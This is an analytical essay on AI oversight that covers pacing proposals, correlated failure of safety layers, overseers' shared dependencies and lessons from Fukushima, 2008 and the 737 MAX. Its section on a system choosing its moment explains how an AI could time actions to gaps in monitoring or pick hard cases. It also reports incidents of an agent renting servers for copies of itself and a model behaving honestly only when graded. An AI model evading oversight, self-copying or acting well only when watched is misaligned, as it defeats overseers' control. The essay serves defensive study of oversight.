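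A wait interrupts the feedback loop before a better model starts to produce its successor, which sets a minimum length for that turn of the loop. By Ord's argument about generation times, this rules out growth to infinity in a finite time, provided that companies can't evade the rule with many small improvements that each fall short of "significantly greater". Growth could still be very fast.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) added the proposed waiting period to the latest takeoff model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait postponed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait postponed it by 37. The effect is small because research continues during the wait with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. On these figures, the proposal would fall far short of the extra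 year or two that Amodei wanted. Other takeoff models might give different results, but the delay should also be small in any that assume successive AI models are close in ability.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, reached a similar judgement with simpler arithmetic. If six more generations of models separate the start of full self-improvement from the loss of control, and research stops completely during each 14-day wait, Anthropic's version delays the loss of control by 84 days. Häggström thinks a company that believes it might destroy the world should stop unconditionally, even if its competitors continue. Amodei rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

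A wait could do more than the number of days gained suggests. Even 126 days would be too short for Congress to respond, but evaluators need only enough time to test each model before it is used in the research that produces the next. If they can do this in 60 days, and an agency can extend the wait when they find a problem, then a body able to stop each generation has time to act. Without the power to extend, the wait would end even if the evaluators had found a problem. Anthropic's voluntary version depends on the company to extend the wait for its own models.

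### Capability thresholds

On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for a different kind of limit, on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before it passed each threshold. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

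Thresholds have an advantage over waiting periods because they do not expire. A 60-day wait becomes less useful if AI makes five times as much progress in that time, but a company that reaches a threshold has to wait for approval however quickly it got there. As with new drugs, the default would be that a company cannot proceed until a regulator approves, rather than that it can proceed unless a regulator objects.

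OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means roughly that the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely ones, so a lower score is better. OpenAI calls this its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity is easy to compute and hard to exaggerate without access to the test text, but it may miss abilities that come from reinforcement learning, better tools or many agents working together. If a threshold were set on perplexity, companies could also look for ways to make models more capable without improving the score.

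The proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Downes (2026), in a commentary titled *People must remain in control of the future*, considers the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is harsh, but it fairly describes the proposal's present effect. A threshold without a number or an enforcer can't stop anything, so for now the proposal doesn't help any institution adapt faster.

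### Sacks's objection

Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, opposes Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. He argues that a large company with one family of models can absorb the fixed costs of audits and risk assessments, but that these requirements do not work for the many small custom models that businesses are building. In his view, the rules would therefore protect Anthropic from competitors in the name of safety.

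The objection is strongest against rules that apply to everybody. Amodei's proposed rule would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which leaves out nearly all the small models that Sacks mentions. It would still burden a start-up trying to catch up with the leaders, though a company can sincerely want a rule that also benefits it. The objection gives Congress a reason to take longer, and any compromise over who must comply takes time as well, but neither side's argument bears on whether AI could outpace the institutions meant to stop it.

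Amodei also wants federal law to be a minimum that states may exceed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, arguing that states must be free to respond as they see fit. Response times alone give a reason to let states go further. California has already passed a law while Congress has not, and a federal ban on state rules would stop the fastest American legislatures from acting.

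The exemption for small models may be hard to sustain. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about models that anybody can download and alter. If open models reach today's frontier in about four months, a rule that covers only the current leaders would soon leave today's most dangerous abilities unregulated. A rule with a fixed threshold would still cover them, but each year it would apply to more of the small companies that Sacks wants to protect.

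## Independent, common-cause and cascading failure

An institution's slowness matters less if another institution can cover for it. While Congress debates a law, a developer's monitors may catch a dangerous model, and if they miss it, an outside evaluator may catch it. Engineers call this defence in depth, which means using several safeguards so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. It is probably the best general reason to doubt that AI could escape every overseer in the same period, but its value depends on how closely the safeguards' failures are related.

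### The Swiss cheese model

The idea comes largely from nuclear engineering, where automatic shutdowns, cooling equipment and sealed buildings all protect the public from a reactor fault. In 1987 the psychologist James Reason and the engineer John Wreathall extended it to people and organisations. According to *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzée and Le Coze, 2020), they sketched the first version on a paper napkin in a pub, with Wreathall drawing overlapping planes and Reason adding the holes.

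Reason (2000), in *Human error*, presented the accident model now known as the Swiss cheese model. Each layer of defence is a slice of cheese, and its weaknesses are holes that constantly open, close and move. A hole in one slice seldom does any harm, but an accident happens when holes in many slices briefly line up and let a hazard through.

Some holes come from active failures, the mistakes and violations of people working directly with the system. At Chernobyl, for example, the operators switched off one safety system after another. Other holes come from latent conditions, which result from earlier decisions by designers and managers and can lie dormant for years. Examples are too few staff or an alarm that nobody trusts. Latent conditions matter more for AI oversight because a single decision can weaken several slices. If a company cuts its safety budget, its testing, monitoring and incident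 reporting may all get worse at the same time.

### The arithmetic of independence

Several mediocre safeguards can together be very reliable if their failures are independent, meaning that one layer's failure makes the others no more likely to fail. For example, if four independent oversight layers each miss a dangerous system one time in ten, the chance that all four miss it is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. A fifth such layer would reduce it to one in 100,000.

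Backup equipment in nuclear plants can fail together far more often than this. Engineers allow for it with the beta-factor model, in which q is the probability that a layer fails, n is the number of layers, and β is the share of a layer's failures whose cause hits every layer at once. The probability that all the layers fail is then roughly

P ≈ βq + ((1−β)q)^n

The first term is the chance of a shared failure, and the second is the chance that every layer fails independently. With q = 0.1, β = 0.1 and n = 4, P is 0.01 + 0.09⁴, or about 1 in 100. A shared cause that accounts for only a tenth of each layer's failures therefore makes joint failure about 100 times as likely as it would be if all failures were independent.

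| Number of layers | β = 0 (independent) | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 93 | 1 in 55 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 508 | 1 in 93 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 912 | 1 in 99 |
| 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 999 | 1 in 100 |

When β is 0.1, layers after the third add almost no safety. Cutting β to 0.01 makes the same four layers about nine times less likely to all fail. Making each layer more reliable also helps, but only if the shared cause becomes rarer too. If engineers fix only the faults specific to each layer, q falls and β rises, so their product, the probability of a shared failure, doesn't change.

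The model is crude because in it a shared cause disables either every layer or none, while a real cause might disable three out of four. Nuclear risk assessments mostly use more detailed versions, which treat failures of two, three or more components separately and draw on plants' operating records. Nobody has comparable records for AI oversight, so the values of q and β used here are only illustrative.

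### Twenty-seven programs

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately built safeguards fail independently. Engineers were then starting to use N-version programming, in which separate teams write versions of the same program, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. Airbus used two versions to control the flaps and slats of its A310. The method's expected benefit depended on the assumption that the versions would fail independently.

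Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a missile defence program that had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the testing would not filter out the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million more random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already run several million.

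Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two of those tests, eight programs failed together.

The gap is much wider for larger groups. Four or more programs failed together on 361 tests, but their individual failure rates imply that this would happen only about once in a billion tests if they failed independently. A small error from assuming that pairs fail independently can therefore become an enormous one for four layers of oversight.

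The students apparently did not copy from one another, since the shared faults appeared in programs from both universities. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the shared mistakes.

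The programs were only 327 to 1,004 lines long, and Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result might not extend to other problems. Redundancy can still help. On more than 90% of the tests where any program failed, only one did. At most eight failed on the same test, so a majority vote of all 27 would have been right every time.

Nobody can put 27 versions of a safety team or a regulator through the same crisis a million times to find out which ones fail together. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence where extremely high reliability is needed. Even to show with 95% confidence that four layers fail together no more than once in 10,000 cases would take about 30,000 trials without a joint failure.

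### Cases that are hard for everyone

Programs can fail together without any contact between their authors. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained this by supposing that some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the share of programmers whose programs would fail on input x. Two programmers picked at random both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is

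E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Assuming independence accounts for only the first term. The second term, the variance of θ, is zero only if every input is equally hard, which is almost never true of a real problem.

Eckhardt and Lee use two coins to illustrate how a shared condition can make failures coincide more often than independence would predict. Each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails under one condition and a 60% chance under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin therefore lands tails half the time overall, and if the coins were independent, both would land tails 25% of the time. Both actually land tails 26% of the time, the average of 0.4² and 0.6², although neither coin affects the other.

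This effect is much larger when failures are rare. In another of their examples, a program fails twice in 10,000 uses on average, and the designers want a voting system that fails less than once in a billion. Five versions would be enough if they failed independently, but the designers need 17.

The same reasoning applies to oversight. Suppose 90% of dangerous cases are easy to catch, and each layer misses 5% of them. The other 10% are hard to catch, and each layer misses 55% of those. Each layer misses 10% of cases overall, but all four miss the same case about 1 time in 109. That is almost as often as in the beta-factor example, even though nothing has disabled any of the layers.

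A fifth layer would reduce this to about 1 in 199, because it has a 45% chance of catching a hard case. If no layer could detect the hard cases, a fifth layer of the same kind would not help. A new overseer's value therefore depends less on its average record than on whether it can catch what the existing ones miss.

Eckhardt and Lee assume that all the programmers come from one population, but a court and an automated monitor have little in common. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) uses a version of the formula that lets the two parties differ. The chance that both fail is the product of their average failure rates plus a covariance, which is positive if they tend to fail on the same cases and negative if they tend to fail on different ones. For example, a judge who knows nothing about code but notices unpaid bills may catch what a monitor misses, and such a pair would fail together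 less often than if their failures were independent.

Ghanem points out that two organisations can be technically, managerially and financially independent and still share blind spots because they use the same AI model. He proposes measuring this overlap by comparing how often a checker misses a system's own flaws with how often it misses flaws that somebody else planted. If it misses the system's own flaws more often, the checker and the system are likely to fail together.

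### Common causes and cascades

In a common-cause failure, one cause acts on several layers without any layer having to damage another. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single kind of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

In a cascading failure, the failure of one layer causes the next to fail. On 14 August 2003 the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, stopped working without anyone noticing. The operators therefore did not respond when power lines sagged into trees and shut down. Each lost line pushed more current onto the others until they shut down too, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power.

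AI oversight could fail in a similar order. If the monitor raises no alarm, the developer has no incident to report. The regulator then has no reason to demand an evaluation, and no case reaches a court, though both institutions may be working properly. Suppose the monitor misses one case in ten, and each later layer has a 50% chance of missing a case that the previous layer missed. The probability that all four miss a case is then 0.1 × 0.5³, or 1 in 80.

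This cascade is about as bad as the common-cause example but would need different prevention. Regulators could break the chain by getting information from somewhere other than the developer, such as protected whistleblowers or their own access to a model's logs. That would be little help if the system had falsified the logs, because everyone who read them would be misled. A cascade also takes time, so people have a chance to stop it partway. Nearly two hours passed between the alarm failure in Ohio and the collapse of the grid.

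An AI system could itself contribute to a cascading failure. *Engineering a Safer World* (2026), an essay from the Future of Life Foundation on AI loss of control, notes that AI can in principle act on any level of the hierarchy meant to control it. For example, AI-driven lobbying could weaken regulators and courts, and automated research could leave a company with fewer employees to notice or report trouble. The essay describes loss of control as a breach at one level followed by escalation. It outlines possible routes but does not estimate how likely they are.

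### Speed as a common cause

Rapid progress in AI can make every layer of oversight out of date, even if each still works as designed. People design each layer for AI systems of roughly a certain ability. A test written for agents that can work for an hour reveals little about agents that can work for a week. A monitor's list of warning signs and a regulator's definition of a dangerous model can become outdated in the same way. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, a more capable system is a harder case for every layer.

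The layers would stop working at different times, though. Suppose each layer works until the length of task that AI can complete has grown by a factor of M. If M is 4 for the weakest of four layers and 32 for the strongest, the first fails after two doublings of task length and the last after five. They fail three doublings apart, however long a doubling takes.

At METR's latest doubling time for task length, 3.6 months, three doublings take almost 11 months. If people can update the weakest layer in six months, it is working again well before the strongest expires. But if task length doubles every six weeks, the last layer expires only 18 weeks after the first. With each layer taking six months to update, none of them works for about eight weeks. Faster progress alone makes the failures overlap, even though the layers are no worse than before and may share no staff, software or funding.

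The argument is sound within its limits, and it means that the conditions on pace and joint failure are not independent. But some layers of oversight do not become obsolete as AI advances. A judge can freeze an account, and a power company can disconnect a data centre, however capable the model inside it is. AI progress could, however, keep them from learning in time that they need to act. Developers can also improve automated monitors with each new model, although monitors built from similar models may share their weaknesses.

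A waiting period like Amodei's could also give evaluators time to update tests that a new model would make out of date, if it lasted long enough. Rapid growth is therefore a common cause of failure mainly for layers that depend on knowing what a system can do, and mainly when nobody delays the system until those layers are ready.

### When the system can choose its moment

The Swiss cheese model was designed for accidents. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, notes that its holes open and close at random and that it draws attention to chance instead of deliberate action. This suits a hospital, where doctors don't time their prescribing errors for when the pharmacist is away, but an AI system that resisted correction might wait to act until a safeguard was missing.

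Suppose four independent layers are each out of action for one hour in ten. A hazard that strikes at one random hour each year gets past all four about once in 10,000 years. But all four are out at once for one hour in every 10,000, or about once every 14 months. A system that could recognise that hour and was willing to wait for it could therefore get past the same four layers in little more than a year on average.

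A system that can choose what it does has a similar advantage. In the earlier example with easy and hard cases, four layers all miss a dangerous case 1 time in 109, because nine cases out of ten are easy. If the system always chose hard cases, it would get past all four layers about 1 time in 11. Ghanem makes the same point about computer security, where an opponent looks for a defence's mistakes and reuses them. An average over typical cases is therefore a poor measure of the risk from such a system.

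If a model behaves well where it expects checks and badly elsewhere, its bad behaviour will coincide with weak oversight, even if it has no elaborate plan or wish to escape. In Højmark and colleagues' experiment, a late version of o3 kept its promise most of the time only when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty.

Still, a system can exploit a gap only if it can recognise one. Overseers can make this harder by inspecting at random times and setting traps that look like gaps. A failed attempt may also expose the system, and a system that waits too long may be replaced. The model of random failures, corrected for common causes, remains reasonable for a system that is merely faulty. It understates the risk to the extent that a system resists correction and knows enough about its overseers to exploit the gaps.

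### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, who ran the experiment on the 27 programs with John Knight, rejects the Swiss cheese model. Larouzée and Le Coze quote her description of it as another version of the 1930s domino model, in which each event triggers the next, with "slices of cheese rather than dominos". She objects that it assumes the barriers are independent, treats the alignment of their holes as partly random, and ignores any underlying cause other than a missing barrier.

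In Leveson's theory, accidents arise from inadequate control across a whole system and can happen even when no part of it has failed. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* applies this theory to AI. An AI system may operate exactly as its developers trained it and still create a hazard, because nobody has adequately constrained how it interacts with its environment.

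Larouzée and Le Coze think that Reason's critics attack a simplified drawing of his Swiss cheese model. A 1993 version included a path by which managers' decisions weaken the barriers directly, even if no operator makes a mistake. That path is effectively a common cause of failure. Reason still considered the model systemic, though he admitted that no crucial experiment could refute it. The defence is fair to Reason, but it doesn't justify the arithmetic that people often attach to his model. If four barriers each fail one time in ten, they will all fail together one time in 10,000 only if their failures are independent.

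Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, begins with the losses people want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. Analysts then map who controls what, from the machine and its operators up to company management, regulators and legislatures. For each controller, they look for actions that would be dangerous to take, to omit or to take at the wrong time, and work out why that might happen. Each controller needs the loop of sensing, deciding and acting that Chin and colleagues describe. *Engineering a Safer World* also lists understanding as a requirement, since a regulator with too few analysts may receive accurate logs and still not know what they mean.

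The two methods would lead to different findings about the shipping company's booking agent, which rented servers for spare copies of itself. Someone using the Swiss cheese model would find a hole in each of four layers and recommend filling them. Someone using Leveson's method would start from a constraint, such as that the agent must not obtain computing power without approval, and find that nobody was responsible for enforcing it. The monitor worked as its builders intended, which was to look for stolen data and malicious code. The company's payment system could have enforced the constraint by requiring approval for each new supplier, but nobody had thought of it as part of AI oversight.

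The method does not produce probabilities, so it cannot settle whether joint failure is closer to 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. Its application to AI is also at an early stage. The STAMP/STPA study focused on a simple control loop and left systems that have many agents or modify their own training for later work. But estimating β first requires knowing what the layers share. If the safety team, the evaluator and the regulator all rely on the same logs, a map of who informs whom will show that dependence much more clearly than a count of the layers.

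## What oversight institutions depend on in common

A safety team, an evaluator, a regulator and a court are formally separate, but they all need information, access, money, staff, legal authority and working computers. If one party can withhold any of these from several institutions, or one mistake can compromise it for all of them, the institutions may fail together. In the beta-factor model, each such dependency raises the share of failures that affect all the institutions at once.

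### Information from the developer

Oversight institutions outside a company learn about its models mainly from the company. August (2026), in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, describes auditing a university whose student chatbot had begun opening personal records it did not need. The engineers had found this in the access logs, fixed it and kept no official record. EU law did not require one, because a chatbot that answers general questions is not a high-risk system. Even in a high-risk system, a near miss that harms nobody would not count as a serious incident. August found out only because the university had chosen to pay for an audit.

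OpenAI's internal teams likewise saw warning signs for weeks before anyone outside the company knew that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. During those weeks, outside evaluators, the European Commission, Congress and the courts were all unknowingly depending on the company to disclose what it had seen.

Even when evaluators get access to a company's internal information, regulators who rely on their findings still depend on what the company discloses. For example, a regulator who relies on METR's finding that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research cannot fully check it because of Anthropic's redactions. If METR misread the evidence, the regulator will repeat the mistake.

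People who rely on the same source can still disagree. In May, METR wrote that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A second reader can correct the first one's reasoning, but neither can account for evidence that the company never collected or never showed them.

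### Access on the developer's terms

On 16 November OpenAI announced that four organisations would assess its work from inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI controls what each of them may see, so they are not four independent layers of oversight. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages. All four would miss a problem if the evidence for it were only in those messages.

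The assessors' limits also affect everyone who reads their reports, including regulators, legislators and OpenAI's own board.

METR, which has told the press that it employs about 35 people, is itself a shared dependency. METR's *Updates* list tests of new models from both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, and METR staff have tested both companies' systems for monitoring their agents. A flaw in METR's methods could therefore weaken oversight of two competing companies at the same time.

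### Money, staff and capture

Regulatory capture is the tendency of a regulator to serve the industry it is supposed to regulate. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries obtain regulation largely for their own benefit, because a few companies with a lot at stake will spend more to influence it than a public that barely notices. The legal scholar James Kwak later described cultural capture, in which regulators come to share the industry's views without being bribed or even tempted, because they went to the same universities as people in the industry, admire the same figures and mix with them socially.

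Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, questions METR's independence on both social and financial grounds. By METR's own account, some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. It refuses cash from the companies but accepts free use of their models for research. Its recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects the money was always meant for METR but admits this can't be proved.

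METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, so the grant is a fairly small part of its income. Its public disagreements with Anthropic don't suggest capture either. The social ties are harder to dismiss, because capture through them would affect which questions METR thinks to ask, and the questions it misses leave no record.

Shared staff connect more layers of oversight than shared funding does. Companies' safety teams, outside evaluators and government testing centres all recruit from the same small group of specialists. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, mentions advertisements for entry-level jobs at Anthropic paying around $400,000. He argues that an evaluator with the same skills and a fifth of the salary will eventually apply to an AI company. Some companies can also buy an entire evaluation organisation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat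 Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

Governments are poorly placed to compete. The Food and Drug Administration spends $2.1 billion a year overseeing drugs, according to Kornbluh, about 200 times the whole budget of the American AI testing centre.

### Political superiors

The testing centre also shows how dependence on one government can affect an oversight institution. In April 2026 its new director, Collin Burns, left within a week of his appointment. Sources told the Washington Post that the administration had pushed him out because he used to work at Anthropic, with which it was then in a dispute (Сизов, 2026, *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку*). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three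 months*). In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to two of the president's advisers.

The centre is part of the Commerce Department, which also controls AI exports. The department and the National Security Agency both answer to the president, and Kornbluh notes that the Supreme Court has now allowed presidents to fire the heads of most independent agencies at will. One decision in the White House could therefore weaken the government's evaluators, regulators and security agencies at once, though not Congress, the courts or the states.

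A short chain of command lets a government act quickly but also reverse itself quickly. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest models in June and lifted the restrictions by the end of the month, after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he was satisfied with the company's safety plans.

### Legal triggers

Laws in the EU, California and New York all use the amount of computation used in training to define which advanced AI models they cover. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10²⁶. A developer might build a model with dangerous abilities using less computation, for example by training a small model on the output of a large one or by letting a model reason for longer when it runs. Such a model could fall outside the automatic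 duties of all three laws, so regulators who have no other connection share this weakness.

The tenfold difference between the thresholds gives some protection, because a model trained with 5×10²⁵ operations would exceed only the European one. The European Commission can also designate a model that falls below its threshold, including after a warning from its scientific panel.

Oversight institutions also often share a trigger, which is a model's release. Outside evaluators often used to test only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The AI Act largely exempts that stage, so both the evaluators and the European regulator were focused on finished products and missed the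 danger in a test environment.

### The same few suppliers

In November 2026 a Microsoft outage cut off email and the Copilot assistant around the world. JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency also had failures that month. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the Trump administration found "zero" indication that the latest outages were linked.

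The outages may nonetheless have had a common cause. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that sources on Wall Street and at the National Security Agency told Congress that security updates caused the trouble. AI models were finding so many flaws that organisations installed more patches at once than their systems could handle. On this account, no outage caused another and no AI supplier failed, but a few companies' models put everybody under the same pressure in the same weeks. The National Security Agency was among those affected and lost its internal network for classified information.

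Oversight institutions may also depend on the same AI model. If an evaluator uses a developer's model to analyse that developer's records, and a government suspends the model because it is misbehaving, the evaluator loses the tool when it needs it most. A regulator that uses the model to read company documents would lose it at the same time.

### The 2008 financial crisis

Rating agencies and government supervisors were meant to be separate checks on American banks. But the banks that created mortgage securities paid the agencies to rate them, and could take their business elsewhere. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the 2008 financial crisis, reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its highest rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities that received this rating that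 year.

The rating agencies' mistakes spread because supervisors had written ratings into their own rules. A bank had to hold $4 of capital against $100 of ordinary mortgages, but only $1.60 if somebody had packaged the mortgages into a security with a top rating. A bad rating therefore disabled two layers of oversight, because it misled both investors and the supervisor, who believed the bank was safe.

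Supervisors also depended on the industry. The Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the lenders it oversaw, and lenders could choose their supervisor by changing their charter. Countrywide, the country's largest mortgage lender, switched to its supervision in 2007. The commission rejected the claim that supervisors had lacked the power to act. The Federal Reserve had been able to set standards for risky mortgages since 1994 but did not adopt broad ones until July 2008.

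The common cause was the mortgage business, which gave the other layers both income and the belief that house prices would not fall nationwide. Several states doubted this early and passed laws against predatory lending, but in 2004 a federal regulator exempted national banks from them. Deposit insurance still worked, and insured customers of the failed banks lost nothing, because the government's promise to repay them didn't depend on accurate mortgage ratings.

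### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant and cut off the power needed to cool its reactors. Three of them melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes. The Japanese parliament's investigation commission called the disaster man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator, TEPCO.

The main regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and staff moved between the two. The agency relied on the operators' technical knowledge. The commission found that the agency and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the site could cause a total loss of power, but TEPCO did not prepare for one and the agency did not require it to. The Nuclear Safety Commission was supposed to check the agency, but in the 1990s it had asked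 the operators to write the justification for leaving a long blackout out of its guidelines.

At Fukushima Daiichi, the operator, both regulators and the ministry above them all failed for the same reason, a shared commitment to keeping the reactors running. New safety rules would have meant expensive repairs and helped the opponents who were suing to close the plants. Most of the plant's emergency generators were also vulnerable to a single event, because they depended on seawater pumps or low-lying electrical panels, and the tsunami disabled them together. One air-cooled generator at reactor 6 stood higher up and kept running, and operators used it to save reactors 5 and 6 after every layer of oversight had failed.

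### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS acted on a false reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The final report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) traced much of the failure to the FAA's practice of letting some Boeing employees certify parts of an aircraft on its behalf. In a survey Boeing carried out in 2016, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

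Boeing made its MCAS flight-control software more powerful during development, but the FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to know did not learn of the change and agreed to leave the software out of the manual. Foreign authorities then largely accepted the FAA's certification. Boeing's internal checks, its delegated certifiers, the FAA and the regulators of every other country where the aircraft flew all failed because Boeing's account of its own software was incomplete.

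After the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, the FAA estimated that the aircraft might have 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair, and no other country grounded them.

Regulators responded differently to the second crash. China grounded the aircraft the next day, 11 March. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the EU followed on 12 March, while the FAA still said it saw no basis for a grounding. Canada acted on the morning of 13 March and the United States that afternoon.

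The 737 MAX groundings are good evidence that separate jurisdictions can help when they can see the evidence for themselves and act on their own. When the plane was certified, foreign authorities had their own laws and staff but depended on information from Boeing through the FAA, so their independence didn't help. By March 2019 the important evidence was two similar crashes, which were public knowledge, and each authority could close its airspace to the plane without US approval. Those that moved first may also have had political motives, but a regulator whose motives differ from the FAA's is still useful because it is less likely to hesitate for the same reasons.

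### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. They would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training methods and its finished products. He cited the precedent of banking, where government supervisors work permanently inside some of the largest banks. The proposal directly addresses overseers' dependence on companies for information, because evaluators working inside a company don't have to wait for it to announce a problem.

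Sam Altman of OpenAI promised similar access on the same day. The arrangements so far differ a good deal.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Employee-like, with company equipment and workspace | Selected models, training data and records, and pre-approved employees | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
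| Limits on publication | The company can redact sensitive information but cannot veto the conclusions | The company can request redaction of confidential information, and must confirm what employees say unless Apollo can prove it independently | The company can request redactions, and results on unreleased models stay private |

Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) are the sources for the terms at Anthropic. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not "employee-level". OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request to see more. Transluce takes no payment, will publish which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

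If an OpenAI employee who is not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule matters because staff who speak up are one of the few sources that could stop one failure from leading to the next. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that no standards for such work exist yet. If OpenAI declines to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can at least tell the public that it declined.

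In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and other specialists proposed that evaluators should have the same access as a company's highly privileged employees, unfiltered communication with its board, secure funding and protection from retaliation. They also wanted each company to have several evaluators, free to say where they disagree. OpenAI has several evaluators but gives them much less access than this. Anthropic gives more access than OpenAI and is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

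### Monitors without penalties

Karpf objects that Amodei's comparison with banking leaves out government enforcement, which makes bank supervision work. Supervisors sit inside banks because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. A company that invites its own monitors can dismiss them. In his view the better comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. Andersen had earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for non-audit work.

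The comparison with Andersen is unfair to evaluators who take no fees, but Karpf is right that evaluators lack power. Neither METR nor Transluce can stop a training run. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly acknowledges that embedding evaluators may achieve little if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions.

Penalties alone aren't enough, however. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, why its supervisors had missed the financial crisis. The supervisors worked inside the banks and had legal authority over them, but Beim found that they deferred to the bankers. One supervisor told him of seeing regulatory capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

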